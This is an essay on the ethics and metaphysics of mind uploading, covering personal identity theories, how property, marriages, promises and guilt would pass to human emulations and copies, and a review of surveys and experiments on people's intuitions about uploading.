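Moral status gives a being claims against everyone. Ownership, marriage, promises and debts create claims between particular people, and those claims depend on what happened between them. So even if a being's moral status rests on its present capacities, what it owns still depends heavily on its past.

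Chalmers finds it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions because BioDave *is* Dave. If that is the reason, DigiDave's claims depend on whether he is Dave too, and philosophers disagree about that. Their disagreement would be less serious if identity mattered less than people suppose.

### Whether identity matters

People can be sorry about a stranger's toothache, but they dread their own. Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, asks what justifies this special concern. The natural answer is that the person in the dentist's chair tomorrow will be me. He rejects that answer and says that most of what matters is psychological continuity. One of his arguments has three steps:

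1. Personal identity just consists in other facts, such as the continuity of a brain or of memory and character.
2. If one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter.
3. So identity itself doesn't matter.

Derek Parfit imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and that surgeons can replace them with healthy duplicates. They could replace a hundredth of the brain at a time, or remove all the old cells before inserting any new ones. Someone who thinks a person lasts as long as his brain does will say that Parfit survives the first procedure and dies in the second. Yet both procedures put the same new cells in the same places, and differ only in the order of the surgeons' work. Parfit thinks this difference can't matter, and that if his ceasing to exist consists only in this difference, it doesn't matter either.

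The imaginary operation that puts the two halves of a brain into separate bodies supports the same conclusion. If only one half survived, the patient would survive with it. If both survive, he can't be identical to both resulting people, but his relation to each is the same as if the other transplant had failed. Parfit compares this to a community where every child is a twin and a child who loses its sibling suffers psychological damage. If triplets are born there, their parents shouldn't grieve that none of them has a twin, because each child needs only one sibling and has two.

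The philosopher Mark Johnston rejects step 2. He argues that facts that don't matter in themselves may matter because of what they add up to. A few strokes of ink, for example, are unimportant unless they make a sheet of paper Ruth's will. Parfit replies with the case of a patient who will never regain consciousness. He thinks that if her heartbeat is worthless in itself, it would be irrational to value it just because it makes the word "alive" apply to her. This is persuasive about her, but most people who agree already think that life without any consciousness is worth little. They can still think it matters whether they themselves will exist tomorrow.

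Johnston also says that the argument would prove too much. If everything consists in the movements of particles, and no particle matters in itself, the same reasoning would imply that nothing matters. The reply is that step 2 concerns a closer relation than this. Someone who understands the concept of a person and knows all about a person's bodily and mental continuity has nothing left to find out about that person's identity, whereas knowing how the particles moved would leave much to find out. This reply works only for readers who already accept step 1.

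The philosopher Johan Gustafsson agrees that identity isn't what matters. In *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person* (2018), he even repairs the argument from division, which he thinks fails as it stands. But he denies that psychological continuity can replace identity unless a brain carries it. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), he borrows Parfit's example of a sleeping pill that lets its user stay awake for an hour and wipes out all memory of the second half-hour. If a man takes it at eleven, nobody will remember in the morning what he is thinking at ten to twelve. If what matters is a chain of memories leading forward, he then has no more reason to care about tomorrow than if he had swallowed a fatal poison, which is absurd.

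One repair lets the chain of memory run backwards as well as forwards. The man at ten to twelve remembers eleven o'clock, and so will the man who wakes up, so the two are linked through that earlier time. But BioDave and DigiDave both remember being Dave, so this repair would also give BioDave a reason to dread DigiDave's toothache as his own. Another repair counts lasting beliefs and desires, which mostly survive the night. But beliefs also pass between people. If DigiDave published a philosophy paper that converted BioDave to his deepest beliefs, BioDave would not become DigiDave's future self. To exclude such cases, Gustafsson requires the continuity of a brain. Under that requirement, a scan might fail to preserve what matters even if the emulation were conscious.

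Gustafsson is right that some causes have to be excluded, but it is less clear that the cause must be a brain. A scan copies Dave's memories, beliefs and habits together, without persuading anyone. A defender of uploading could accept the scan as a cause and reject the philosophy paper as one. Gustafsson also says that anyone who insists on the normal cause needs to explain why it matters.

Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us to a computer. The answer depends on which interests he means. Parfit points out that people want their hopes and ambitions fulfilled, and that they care about some later people as they care about relatives. They also look forward to experiences of their own. Ruth, for example, wants somebody to finish the arithmetic textbook she was writing and to ring her son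 on Sundays. A new person with her knowledge and affections could do both. Weir suggests that transhumanists could look for a rationale that doesn't involve their own survival, and finishing the textbook would be a modest one. But Ruth also wants to taste her son's cooking again, and she won't get that if somebody else tastes it instead.

Olson's kidnapping test also counts against uploading, since he would much rather the kidnappers tortured the computer person than the man with his body. One could object that this shows only that he cares *more* about the branch with his body. Ruth has no such branch, so she might reasonably care about her emulation in a way that he doesn't care about his. Olson replies that no philosopher he knows of thinks what matters depends on who else exists. That is a serious reply, and a customer who wants to live on shouldn't assume that a scan is as good as survival.

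Even if Parfit is right about Dave's reasons to care about the people who come after him, his argument doesn't establish whom Dave's bank should pay.

### Dividing an estate

Suppose Dave owns 900,000 in savings and property. A company scans him without harming him and starts two emulations from the scan. All three remember earning the money. The table compares three ways of dividing it.

| Rule | BioDave | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | What supports it |
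|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the original | 900,000 | 0 | 0 | Animalism, brain-based views and closest-continuer theories |
| Equal shares | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | The view that Dave divides, or that three people shared his earlier life |
| An agreement made before the scan | 600,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | An owner's right to decide, whatever the truth about identity |

Giving everything to BioDave fits ordinary ideas about ownership, since people don't lose their property by being scanned. But the copies would then wake up with nothing, and someone has to pay for their hardware. If running each copy costs 5,000 a year, the company and Dave may owe each one that much for having created it, just as parents owe a child food but not half their house.

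Equal shares are harder to defend than they look. Chalmers says that if Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, whether the two have the same rights becomes an uncomfortable question. A person could have what matters in survival without having a title to property. A better argument for equal shares starts from the American philosopher David Lewis's account of division, which Parfit criticised in 1976. Lewis held that the people who emerge from a division existed all along and shared their earlier stages. If so, three men earned Dave's money together, and co-owners usually expect equal shares.

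This account makes copying profitable. If Copy 1 makes seven more copies of himself before the property is divided, there are ten claimants with 90,000 each, and his group of eight gets 720,000. The account also implies that the number of people who owned Dave's house last year depends on how many copies Copy 1 made this morning. A court could remove the incentive by giving 300,000 to each of the original three branches, so that each member of Copy 1's group would get 37,500. Inheritance law often divides a dead parent's share among grandchildren in a similar way. But that rule is based on fairness and convenience, not on a theory of identity.

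The agreement in the table gives each copy enough for thirty years of hardware, and it doesn't require anyone to find out who is Dave. If the copies are Dave, they signed it, and if they are new people, they are receiving a gift, which can be offered without their prior consent. Parfit thinks the law may have to answer questions about identity that have no interesting answer. He calls such answers "mere decisions", and Dave seems the right person to make this one.

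Dave's power to decide has limits. The law should require him to provide for his copies' upkeep, since he might expect to get up from the scanner as BioDave and leave them nothing. A clause that let BioDave delete a copy whenever he liked should have no force, because if the copy is somebody else, Dave had no right to sign away its life, and if it is Dave, he was trying to sign himself into slavery.

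After a destructive scan, the emulation has no surviving original to share property with. If the emulation is Ruth, her will has not yet taken effect, but if it isn't, her son may inherit everything, including the money that would have kept the emulation running. Ruth could have spared them a lawsuit by setting aside money for the emulation, whether or not it was her.

### Marriages, promises and guilt

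Dave's wife agreed to marry one man, so she hasn't agreed to three husbands, even if Dave divided in the scanner and all three men love her equally. She may want to talk to the copies or may find it unbearable. Her reasons count as much as theirs, and the decision is hers whichever theory about what matters in Dave's survival is right.

Promises vary in what they require. If Dave borrowed 9,000 from a friend, the friend can recover 9,000 from the three of them, not 27,000. Under the agreement, it would be fair for BioDave to repay 6,000 and each copy 1,500, since they split the assets in that proportion. If Dave promised to be best man at a wedding, the groom can choose which of them he wants, or ask his own brother instead. But Dave also promised a friend that he would tell nobody about her illness, and both copies now know about it. Each copy should keep quiet even if he is a new person,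 because gossip would hurt her just as much whoever it came from.

Suppose instead that Dave stole 60,000 from his employer a year before the scan. Whoever holds the money should return it, because even an innocent heir has no right to stolen goods. It is harder to decide whom to punish. Olson suggests that a future person who is me will be responsible for what I do now and will deserve compensation for my efforts. If all three men are Dave in the sense that matters for guilt, sentencing each to three years is less strange than it sounds, since three burglars who work together may each serve a full term. If the copies are new people, they are innocent, even if they vividly remember the theft.

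In a 1971 paper, Parfit attacked the belief that we can't answer questions about responsibility until we have answered the question of identity. A court could instead ask whether a copy still approves of the theft, whether he profited from it and whether he is likely to steal again. The answers might justify supervision or a ban on handling other people's money. But someone who thinks that punishment has to be deserved, and that only the thief can deserve it, would still have to settle the question of identity or leave the copies unpunished.

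A copy who claims a third of Dave's savings on the grounds that he is Dave can't then deny responsibility for Dave's theft by saying he is someone else. He could still keep a gift without being guilty of the theft, because his right to a gift doesn't depend on his being Dave.

### When other people decide

Sim Bamford, a researcher, and John Danaher, a legal scholar, think that other people's acceptance decides much of what philosophers say depends on brains or memories. Their paper *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)* (2017) separates Ruth's question before the scan, whether *she* will wake up, from her neighbours' question afterwards, whether they should give the emulation her roles, rights and duties.

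The authors compare a wristwatch with a prime minister. People had to make the watch, but it would still be a watch if their society collapsed. A prime minister would lose the office, because other people's acceptance is part of what makes someone prime minister. The authors think a person's identity, as other people see it, is mostly like the office. They think society also shapes how people see themselves, but mainly as a cause, as with the watch.

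Bamford and Danaher's example is the Dalai Lama, whom Tibetan Buddhists regard as the reincarnation of his predecessors. The present Dalai Lama, the fourteenth, was recognised at two and confirmed by officials at four. Searchers in this tradition may follow a letter from the last holder, or test whether a child can pick out his belongings and recognise his friends. If several children seem suitable, a divination with balls of dough can decide between them. Disciples then bring up the chosen child in the role and teach him about his predecessor's life, so that he grows to fit the role. Bamford and Danaher don't share the belief in reincarnation, but they use the case to show that a society can pass an identity from one body to another without any technology.

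They also mention Scott Bolzan, an American who lost his memories and resumed his old identity with his family's help. Ruth's emulation may have her memories but find that nobody recognises it as her. Recognition can therefore determine much of what an emulation may claim. For example, a parliament could give an emulation the right to inherit its original's pension.

A parliament could not make it true that Ruth wakes up after the scan. If she ceases to exist when the technicians slice her brain, that is so even in a country where everyone calls scanning a form of travel. The authors disagree about how far their view goes. One thinks there are only beliefs about identity and no objective truth. The other worries that this misses something, and thinks a hermit who had never met anyone would still have an identity, though a poor one.

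A community can also recognise the wrong person. Bamford and Danaher observe that falsely convicting a man of theft changes how others treat him and how he sees himself, but doesn't make him a thief. They expect people to accept an emulation more readily if it has the original's face, appears without a long delay and changes only gradually. They say they are predicting what will persuade people, not defending it. The company could put Ruth's face on a robot only for commercial reasons, and her neighbours would find it more convincing without having better evidence that it was Ruth. A fair procedure would have to consider better evidence than a face and hear from both the emulation and Ruth's son. It should have no power to decide whether the emulation's pain counts.

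### Keeping what already exists

Ruth's son could welcome the emulation, give it half the house and still feel that he had lost his mother. Someone who accepts Parfit's view of identity might call this a confusion. Parfit thought his view supported a more impersonal ethics, but Adams (1989) strongly disagreed in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*. The son doesn't need a special theory of persons to feel this loss, since most people still want an original painting even though they think it is only canvas and paint.

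The Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He thought that people have a reason to keep valuable things that already exist, and not just to maximise the amount of value in the world. If a college replaced a fine old hall with a slightly finer one, there would be more value, but something valuable would also be lost. Cohen called this kind of value "particular value". He distinguished it from "personal value", which a thing has for someone because of their relationship to it. His example of personal value was an eraser he had used for 46 years, since he became a lecturer. It had worn down to a dingy lump, but he didn't want to swap it for a new one or even an exact duplicate.

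Olson makes a related comparison with the Rosetta Stone, an inscribed slab that people carved by hand in Egypt in the second century BC. If Martians made a replica today that matched it down to the last atom, visitors who had queued to see the original would feel cheated by the replica. Similarly, the emulation may match Ruth in every quality her son can name without being the woman who carried him to school.

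Cohen's eraser example also suggests that a thing can change a great deal and still be the particular thing someone values. So gradual replacement might preserve what the son cares about, provided the person at the end is still his mother, but a scan probably would not.

Cohen proposed a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, which other reasons can outweigh. It has little weight in Ruth's case, because the illness would have destroyed her body within weeks anyway. It counts for much more against scanning a healthy woman of forty. Her value to her family gives her a reason to stay as she is, but she isn't their property, and they have no right to forbid the scan just because they would miss the original.

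Cohen's principle also applies to the emulation, because once it exists, it is a particular valuable being with a life of its own. The principle would count against the company deleting it to start a more cheerful version from the same scan.

Love for a person works in a similar way. The son wouldn't exchange Ruth for a woman with more patience and better jokes, so he didn't love her only for those qualities, and the emulation can't become his mother just by having the right ones. He might still grow to love it, partly because it remembers his childhood. A widower who remarries hasn't replaced his first wife, and nobody thinks his second wife may be treated badly because she is somebody else. The son's loss likewise concerns Ruth and him, and doesn't lower the emulation's moral status.

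### Agar's wager

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that it would be irrational for healthy people to upload. He treats uploading as a bet, without trying to prove that it fails, and names the bet after Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for a mind. If Searle is wrong, a woman who uploads may gain a longer life and greater abilities. If Searle is right, she dies and a machine that feels nothing replaces her. If she keeps her body, she misses those benefits but is alive either way. Agar expects medicine to offer much longer and healthier lives by the time anyone can upload, so she would risk a great deal by uploading.

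Whether uploading is a good bet depends on how long she would live otherwise. Suppose she has 50 years left, or 1,000 if she survives uploading. If only the number of years counts, she should upload as long as her chance of surviving it is above 5%. If medicine could give her 500 years, the chance would have to be above 50%. For Ruth, with perhaps four weeks to live, one chance in 13,000 would be enough.

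A healthy person can reasonably refuse to risk a good life for a tiny chance of an enormously long one. A critic could say that ten thousand years, or a million, would make uploading worthwhile at almost any odds, but it isn't obvious that a life's thousandth year is worth as much as its fiftieth. She also can't easily learn more by waiting, because an emulation that felt nothing would still report that the procedure had gone well. The same caution applies if computers can be conscious but a scan doesn't preserve the person. Agar's argument is therefore convincing for healthy people who doubt that they would survive uploading, but much weaker for the dying.

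Agar also thinks that some experiences are valuable to humans because of the kind of creature humans are, and that radical enhancement could leave people unable to value those experiences. A woman who made herself a thousand times cleverer might no longer care for card games with her sister. This is a reason to be careful about altering an emulation's mind. It is a weaker objection to an emulation that keeps the original person's tastes and has someone to share them with.

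## What ordinary people and philosophers believe

Philosophers often appeal to what most people would say about these cases. Critics of animalism rely on the common reaction that if surgeons moved Ruth's brain, she would go with it, and Walker expects most people to choose a healthy replica over a stroke. Researchers can test such claims by asking people. They have asked about dead mice, duplicated hamsters and a scientist who uploads himself, but hardly ever about moral status.

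### Do people feel separate from their bodies?

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that people are intuitive dualists, who naturally treat minds as separate from bodies whatever they later learn about the brain. *Does the body survive death?* (Watson-Jones et al., 2016) cites his remark that people feel they occupy their bodies, not that they are bodies. If Bloom is right, philosophers have to teach the idea that mind and body are one, and moving Ruth's mind into a computer should sound natural to most people.

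Much of the evidence concerns death. In 2004 Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund published an experiment in which children heard about a mouse that an alligator had eaten. The children were more willing to say that the dead mouse still had emotions, such as fear, than bodily states, such as hunger.

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, in *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs* (2021), looked for this pattern in six populations, including non-Western ones. They found it, but they don't think it supports Bloom. Suppose that 30 people in 100 say a dead woman still loves her son, and 10 say she is still hungry. More people think her love continues than her hunger, as Bloom's theory predicts, but 70 of the 100 think her love ended when she died. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people assume by default that mental states stop when the body dies, which they call "intuitive materialism", though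 people are also able to adopt dualism.

A larger study, *Does she still love and feel hungry?*, put similar questions to 10,195 people in 24 countries. It found the same gap between mental and bodily states, which was wider among religious people. But in most countries the most common answer was that all the states had ceased. More people said they believed in an afterlife than said any particular state continued, so a mourner may sincerely say his mother is in heaven without having much idea what she thinks or feels there.

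Some evidence favours Bloom. Chudek et al. (2014) found that people in Fiji with more Western education gave fewer dualist answers. The study's data fitted the idea that dualism appears early and everywhere far better than the idea that it spreads with Western culture. Western schooling is therefore an unlikely source of dualism, though religion or local tradition could still be one.

Mitch Hodge made a different objection to Bloom in 2008. According to Cognition and Culture's *Are humans intuitive dualists?*, he pointed out that people in many cultures picture the dead with bodies. The post expresses doubt that this is strong evidence, and it may not be, since a storyteller who believed in bodiless minds would still want characters that listeners could picture. Hodge later added on the same site that people, at least in the West, don't seem to treat the soul and the mind as the same thing.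 If so, someone who says that Ruth's soul lives on may not mean that her memories do.

These results count against the claim that everyone starts out as a dualist, but they don't show that people believe in mind-body unity. People who say that a dead woman no longer loves her son may think that a mind needs a living body, not that a person *is* one. Watson-Jones et al. also note that people often explain a single death in both natural and supernatural terms, so many may have no settled view. And because questions about death don't include the possibility of a new body, the answers can't show whether people think the dead woman would need her old one.

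### The duplicated hamster

Duplication experiments do provide a new body. *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, 2012) reports five studies with children aged five and six. Hood explained in HuffPost that young children aren't good at answering thought experiments, so his team staged one. The children saw a machine with flashing lights that seemed to copy whatever the experimenter put inside. They then met a live hamster and were told that it had a blue heart, a broken tooth and a marble in its stomach. They also gave it memories by showing it a picture, whispering their names to it and tickling it. A hidden experimenter then used a second animal to make it look as though the machine had copied the hamster.

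The children thought that the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. They were more willing to believe that the machine could copy a digital camera's record of events than a hamster's memories, so they didn't simply think that records of the past are impossible to copy. They thought even fewer memories had transferred when the first hamster had a name.

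Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, turned the trick into a written story for adults. In their first study, 98 online workers read about a machine that copies things perfectly, molecule for molecule. It copies a laboratory hamster called Jimmy, and the copy is named Bert. The participants rated whether each hamster had a list of physical properties, such as a limp, and mental ones, such as a fear of the cruel lab intern, on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"). Bert's average was 5.8 for the physical properties and 3.9 for the mental ones. Anyone who thinks a hamster's fears depend entirely on its brain should have given Bert about the same score for both.

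Forstmann and Burgmer then varied the story. The table shows the average scores for the copy in each version.

| What the machine copied | Participants | Physical properties | Mental properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hamster with a name | 98 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| A hamster without a name | 58 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| A human scientist | 67 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| A robot | 55 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

People thought the robot's "mental" properties, such as solving a maths puzzle quickly, copied as well as its physical ones. This is decent evidence that the gap between physical and mental properties for living creatures is specifically about minds. But some of the gap for the scientist probably has another cause, because people also gave the *original* scientist lower scores for mental properties after the procedure.

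In another study, 73 participants had to remember a string of characters while they answered. The gap was about 1.8 for those with a difficult string and 0.9 for those who only had to remember "1234567". Forstmann and Burgmer infer that people start with a dualist reaction and need mental effort to correct it. This is compatible with the conclusion of Barrett and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because the two teams asked about different things. Someone can consistently believe both that a mind dies with its body and that nobody could copy it.

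The experiments are weaker evidence of dualism than their titles suggest. A score of 3.9 is almost exactly "undecided", and the average score for the copied scientist leaned towards the view that he kept his mental properties. The wording also matters, because one of Jimmy's properties was that he vividly remembers his sister, whom Bert has never met. People who deny that Bert remembers her may only be applying the ordinary rule that nobody can remember what happened to somebody else. That rule can't explain the whole result, because a copied fear of the intern can be real without Bert having met anyone.

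Part of the effect might also come from ordinary speech. Corriveau, Pasquini and Harris (2005) investigated whether children hear and say more about the mind than about the brain in conversations about remembering, deciding or dreaming. If they do, they might learn to treat the mind as a separate thing just by learning to talk.

The most relevant result for Ruth is that participants in Forstmann and Burgmer's last two studies gave less dualistic answers when the machine rebuilt a creature from its original molecules than when it used new ones. If the mind were separate from matter, as Descartes thought, it's hard to see why the original molecules would make a difference. Forstmann and Burgmer suggest that people credit living beings with a hidden essence. The participants seem to have thought this essence was more likely to return with the original matter.

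This comparison is the closest the experiments come to testing material continuity directly, because the two creatures have the same structure and the same kind of tissue, but only one is made of the original matter. The result suggests that many people would see less of Ruth in the woman with the regrown brain (case E) than in a Ruth rebuilt from her own atoms. But the participants were judging which mental states a creature had kept, not its moral status. Someone may doubt that Bert has inherited Jimmy's fear of the intern and still think it would be cruel to step on Bert.

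### What people say about their own survival

People's views about identity also depend on how the question is put. In "Intuitions about Personal Identity" (2010), Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno tested Bernard Williams's suggestion that different versions of a thought experiment draw out opposite reactions. When they asked in general terms what a person needs to survive, people tended to mention memory and other psychological features. When they presented a concrete story in which a man loses his memories and then faces pain, many were more inclined to say that he would still be there to feel it. Even after considering such a case, most participants still emphasised psychology when they answered the general question.

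Nichols and Bruno take this as some support for the psychological view, if intuitions should count at all in judging theories of identity. The support is modest, because neither reaction is obviously a mistake, and a person who gives the general answer may still dread the pain. The patient also keeps his brain, as in Williams's own example, so the results don't show what the same people would say about a scan.

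Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people recruited online to imagine being uploaded. Participants used a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters with clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. They spent an average of 71 minutes on it, so they had more time to think than people usually get in a survey. Just over half wanted a physical body after uploading, and many others said it would depend on the body. Life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice, and few people liked the idea of a robot body.

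So most of these participants wanted a body, but not necessarily the one they had. Their answers are about what they would enjoy, and they may have been picturing the clumsy avatars of today's virtual worlds. Someone who would hate to live in a robot can still think that anyone who does deserves decent treatment.

### Who approves of uploading?

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy what each neuron does to a computer. When the machines have finished, they shut down, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then judged what he had done, for example whether it was immoral and whether it should be illegal.

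The first study surveyed 268 Americans online. Those who attached more importance to moral purity, the idea that some acts are degrading even if they hurt nobody, condemned the scientist more. Each additional point on the seven-point purity scale went with about a quarter of a point more disapproval. Religious people also disapproved more, while science fiction fans disapproved less. The results for purity and science fiction were similar among 160 visitors to a public library in Finland, but religion made no difference there once the researchers accounted for participants' moral outlook.

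Later studies in the series found that people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters were more likely to condemn uploading. People who feared death more were more likely to approve of it, as were people who condemned suicide. The suicide result would be puzzling if participants thought the scientist was killing himself, so they may have seen the upload as a way for him to avoid death. The story encourages that reading by saying that *he* wakes up.

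Laakasuo and colleagues examined two factors that bear on bodily continuity. In the Finnish study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Approval didn't differ detectably between the four destinations, although only the chimpanzee was alive. With about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small difference. Across the series of studies, the researchers also ruled out the death of the scientist's body as an explanation for their findings. Approval therefore seems to depend more on who is judging than on what happens to the organic body.

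*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) gave a version of the same story to 1,007 people recruited online. About a third were atheists and nearly another third agnostics, so they were hardly typical of the world's population. On a seven-point scale, average approval was 4.6 among people who thought that nothing survives death, 4.2 among the uncertain and 3.9 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. This is the opposite of what one would expect if belief in a separate soul made uploading seem natural. Perhaps believers expect their souls to go somewhere better, or think they don't need a computer to survive death.

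People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. The correlation was only −0.19, so this feeling accounts for less than 4% of the variation in approval. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't show that either belief causes approval or disapproval. The researchers had the body die in every version to stop participants wondering about two copies of the same mind, so the study can't show how a surviving body would have affected approval.

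### Philosophers and people who plan to be preserved

The PhilPapers Survey ran online in October and November 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 professional philosophers invited completed it. On replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 27.5% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 54.2% towards the view that the person dies. On a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, 35.2% favoured survival and 40.1% favoured death.

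Teletransportation and uploading both end the old body, but only teletransportation supplies a new living one. The traveller who steps out is in much the same position as the woman with the regrown brain, and the upload is in the same position as Ruth's emulation. The share of philosophers who call the outcome survival is about 8 percentage points lower for uploading than for teletransportation, and the share who call it death is 14 points higher. Some philosophers therefore seem to care what the new brain is made of, though even with a living brain, more call teletransportation death than survival. The comparison is rough because about 1,600 people answered the question about teletransportation and only about 1,000 answered the one about uploading.

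Only 19.1% of respondents favoured a biological view of personal identity, such as animalism, while 43.7% favoured a psychological view. Another 14.9% thought identity was a further fact beyond biology and psychology. Even if everyone in the biological and further-fact groups had answered "death" to uploading, they would have made up only about 34% of respondents, well short of the 54.2% who gave that answer. Many of those who answered "death" must therefore have had other reasons. They may think that a scan is the wrong kind of cause for psychological continuity, or that an emulation would have no mental life to continue.

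The survey question closest to moral status was about consciousness. Asked whether some future AI systems are conscious, 39.2% of respondents said yes, 26.8% said no, and the rest gave neither answer. For comparison, 34.5% thought some flies are conscious. A philosopher who accepts that some future AI system will be conscious might still exclude emulations, but a close copy of a human brain is presumably one of the better candidates. These opinions date from two years before ChatGPT was released and may have changed.

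People who work on preserving brains are much more optimistic about survival. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, to take part in a survey. Only 22 replied. Sixteen of them (73%) at least leaned towards the view that a full brain emulation would be genuine revival, and five (23%) leaned the other way. The sample is tiny, and the practitioners have careers and often personal hopes invested in the field. But loyalty to the field doesn't fully explain the result, because some people in biostasis want doctors to repair the original tissue and have no use for emulation.

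Opinion is more evenly divided among people interested in being frozen after death. Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* found that about half thought an emulation from a destructive scan would be them in the ways that matter. It also reports that each side tends to regard the other as deluded.

Actual emulations might not end this disagreement, because each would report the opinion it inherited from the original person. One of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would stay enthusiastic, while the emulation of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was.

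### Approval, survival and moral status

Ruth's son might think that the laboratory killed his mother and should never have offered the procedure, but also that it would be monstrous for the company to torture the emulation. These views are consistent. He would count as an opponent of uploading in Laakasuo and colleagues' studies and choose "death" in the philosophers' survey, yet give the emulation full moral status. Some people may even condemn uploading *because* they think emulations could suffer, much as people who object to factory farming usually do so because they think hens matter.

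Conversely, an investor could approve of uploading because he expects emulations to be useful machines that feel nothing, and see no harm in deleting them. So whether people approve of uploading is a poor guide to whether they think emulations have moral status. Whether they believe the person survives uploading is a slightly better guide, since most people who think Ruth is in the computer would presumably object to anyone hurting her there. But people who think Ruth isn't there could still think somebody else is.

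The table shows what the main studies measured and whether they varied anything about the old body.

| Study | Who answered | What it measured | What varied in the old body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood and colleagues | Children aged five and six | Which properties a copy has | Nothing |
| Forstmann and Burgmer | Online workers and German students | Which properties a copy has | Original or new molecules |
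| Laakasuo and colleagues | Americans and Finns | Approval | Whether the body dies |
| *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* | Online participants | Approval | Nothing, because it always dies |
| Thornton and colleagues | Online participants | Preferences about one's own upload | Nothing |
| PhilPapers Survey | Professional philosophers | Survival | Nothing |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Biostasis practitioners | Survival | Nothing |

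None of these studies measures moral status, but the cryonics survey comes closer with a question about scientists who create and delete thousands of simulated worm brains that reportedly feel pain. Half of the respondents weren't bothered at all. But respondents were also asked whether such worms were plausible, and the survey's author admits that they could have been bothered by the suffering, the deletions or both. In another question, respondents imagined that they had woken from preservation while a digital copy of their mind was doing menial work, such as running space probes. A third of those who found this plausible were very bothered. The original is alive in that scenario, so at least some people's concern for a copy doesn't depend on the original being gone.

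In its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asks Americans how much moral concern they have for various artificial beings, including exact digital copies of human brains. The question is relevant, but its wording omits what happened to the people whose brains were copied. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom compared how children of different ages and adults judge the moral standing of a boy and a robot, and also asked participants to make choices about donations. The robot had never been a human being, so the study can't show whether having once had a living body affects these judgments.

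No published experiment appears to vary how much living tissue a digitised person keeps and then ask participants about that person's moral status, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Participants could read about Dave at the end of gradual replacement. Half would read that his brainstem is still alive, and the other half that everything is artificial. Within each half, some would also learn that Dave feels pain exactly as he used to. All participants would then say how wrong it would be to burn his hand for fun, and separately whether he is still Dave and whether the surgery should be legal.

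If the living brainstem made burning him seem worse only to participants who hadn't been told whether he feels pain, they were probably treating the tissue as evidence that he could feel. If it made the same difference to participants who had been told that he feels pain, they would seem to value the tissue itself. The researchers would have to check that participants believed the story. Forstmann and Burgmer told participants in their first study that the copying machine was perfect, but only about 30% gave the two hamsters the same physical scores.

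### How far to trust these reactions

A philosopher can't simply ignore intuitions, because moral arguments have to start from something. Few people could prove that pain is bad, or think they need to. If a theory implied that torturing orphans was fine, most people would rightly reject it. Bradley and Saad's story of Emma relies on readers' intuitions, and so does Schwitzgebel and Garza's story of people with hidden artificial brains.

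There is also a case for listening to ordinary speakers about identity in particular. People developed the concept of a person for everyday purposes such as keeping promises, raising children and burying the dead, so their judgements about who is who are some evidence of what the concept means. A reaction that persists across countries and after careful thought is harder to dismiss as a local habit.

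But people in the experiments also reacted to things that can't matter. Giving a hamster a name doesn't change what a machine copies from its brain, yet it lowered the children's estimates of how much the copy remembered. It is also hard to see how a person's disgust about sex could be evidence of whether uploading is wrong. The effect of the difficult string of characters is less clear-cut, because although people's answers change when they have less attention to spare, quick answers aren't always wrong.

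The preference for original molecules is harder to assess. It is probably mistaken as a belief about fear. A water molecule works the same way wherever it has been, so a hamster rebuilt from new molecules in the same arrangement should be just as frightened of the intern. But the preference may not be mistaken as a belief about identity. Animalists and their opponents disagree about whether a living thing can survive losing all its matter at once, so calling the original matter irrelevant to identity would assume that the animalists are wrong.

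A more general reason to doubt these reactions is that nobody has met a person whose mind continued without their original living body. People would therefore associate the mind with the body whether or not the connection was essential. Someone who had seen only candles and oil lamps might feel certain that light needs a flame, but that certainty would not be evidence about light bulbs. Reactions in favour of uploading are open to similar doubt, because science fiction fans have seen many characters wake up inside computers, and writers can depict this without knowing whether it is possible.

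Philosophers have at least thought about the cases, so their two-to-one majority for "death" gives a healthy person a reason to hesitate before a destructive scan. That reason is weaker than the number of respondents suggests, because they have mostly read the same books and argued about the same examples. The majority is also only evidence that the person would not survive, not that the emulation would lack moral status.

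Suppose someone ran the missing experiment and found that 80% of people thought Dave mattered less once his brainstem was artificial, even though they accepted that he felt the same pain. Legislators would need to know this, because a law protecting him might be unpopular and easy to evade. The result would also be some evidence that philosophers had overlooked a reason to give him less moral weight. But large majorities have been badly wrong before about who counts, including in societies that accepted slavery. The 80% would still have to explain why injuring Dave is less wrong when it hurts him just as much.
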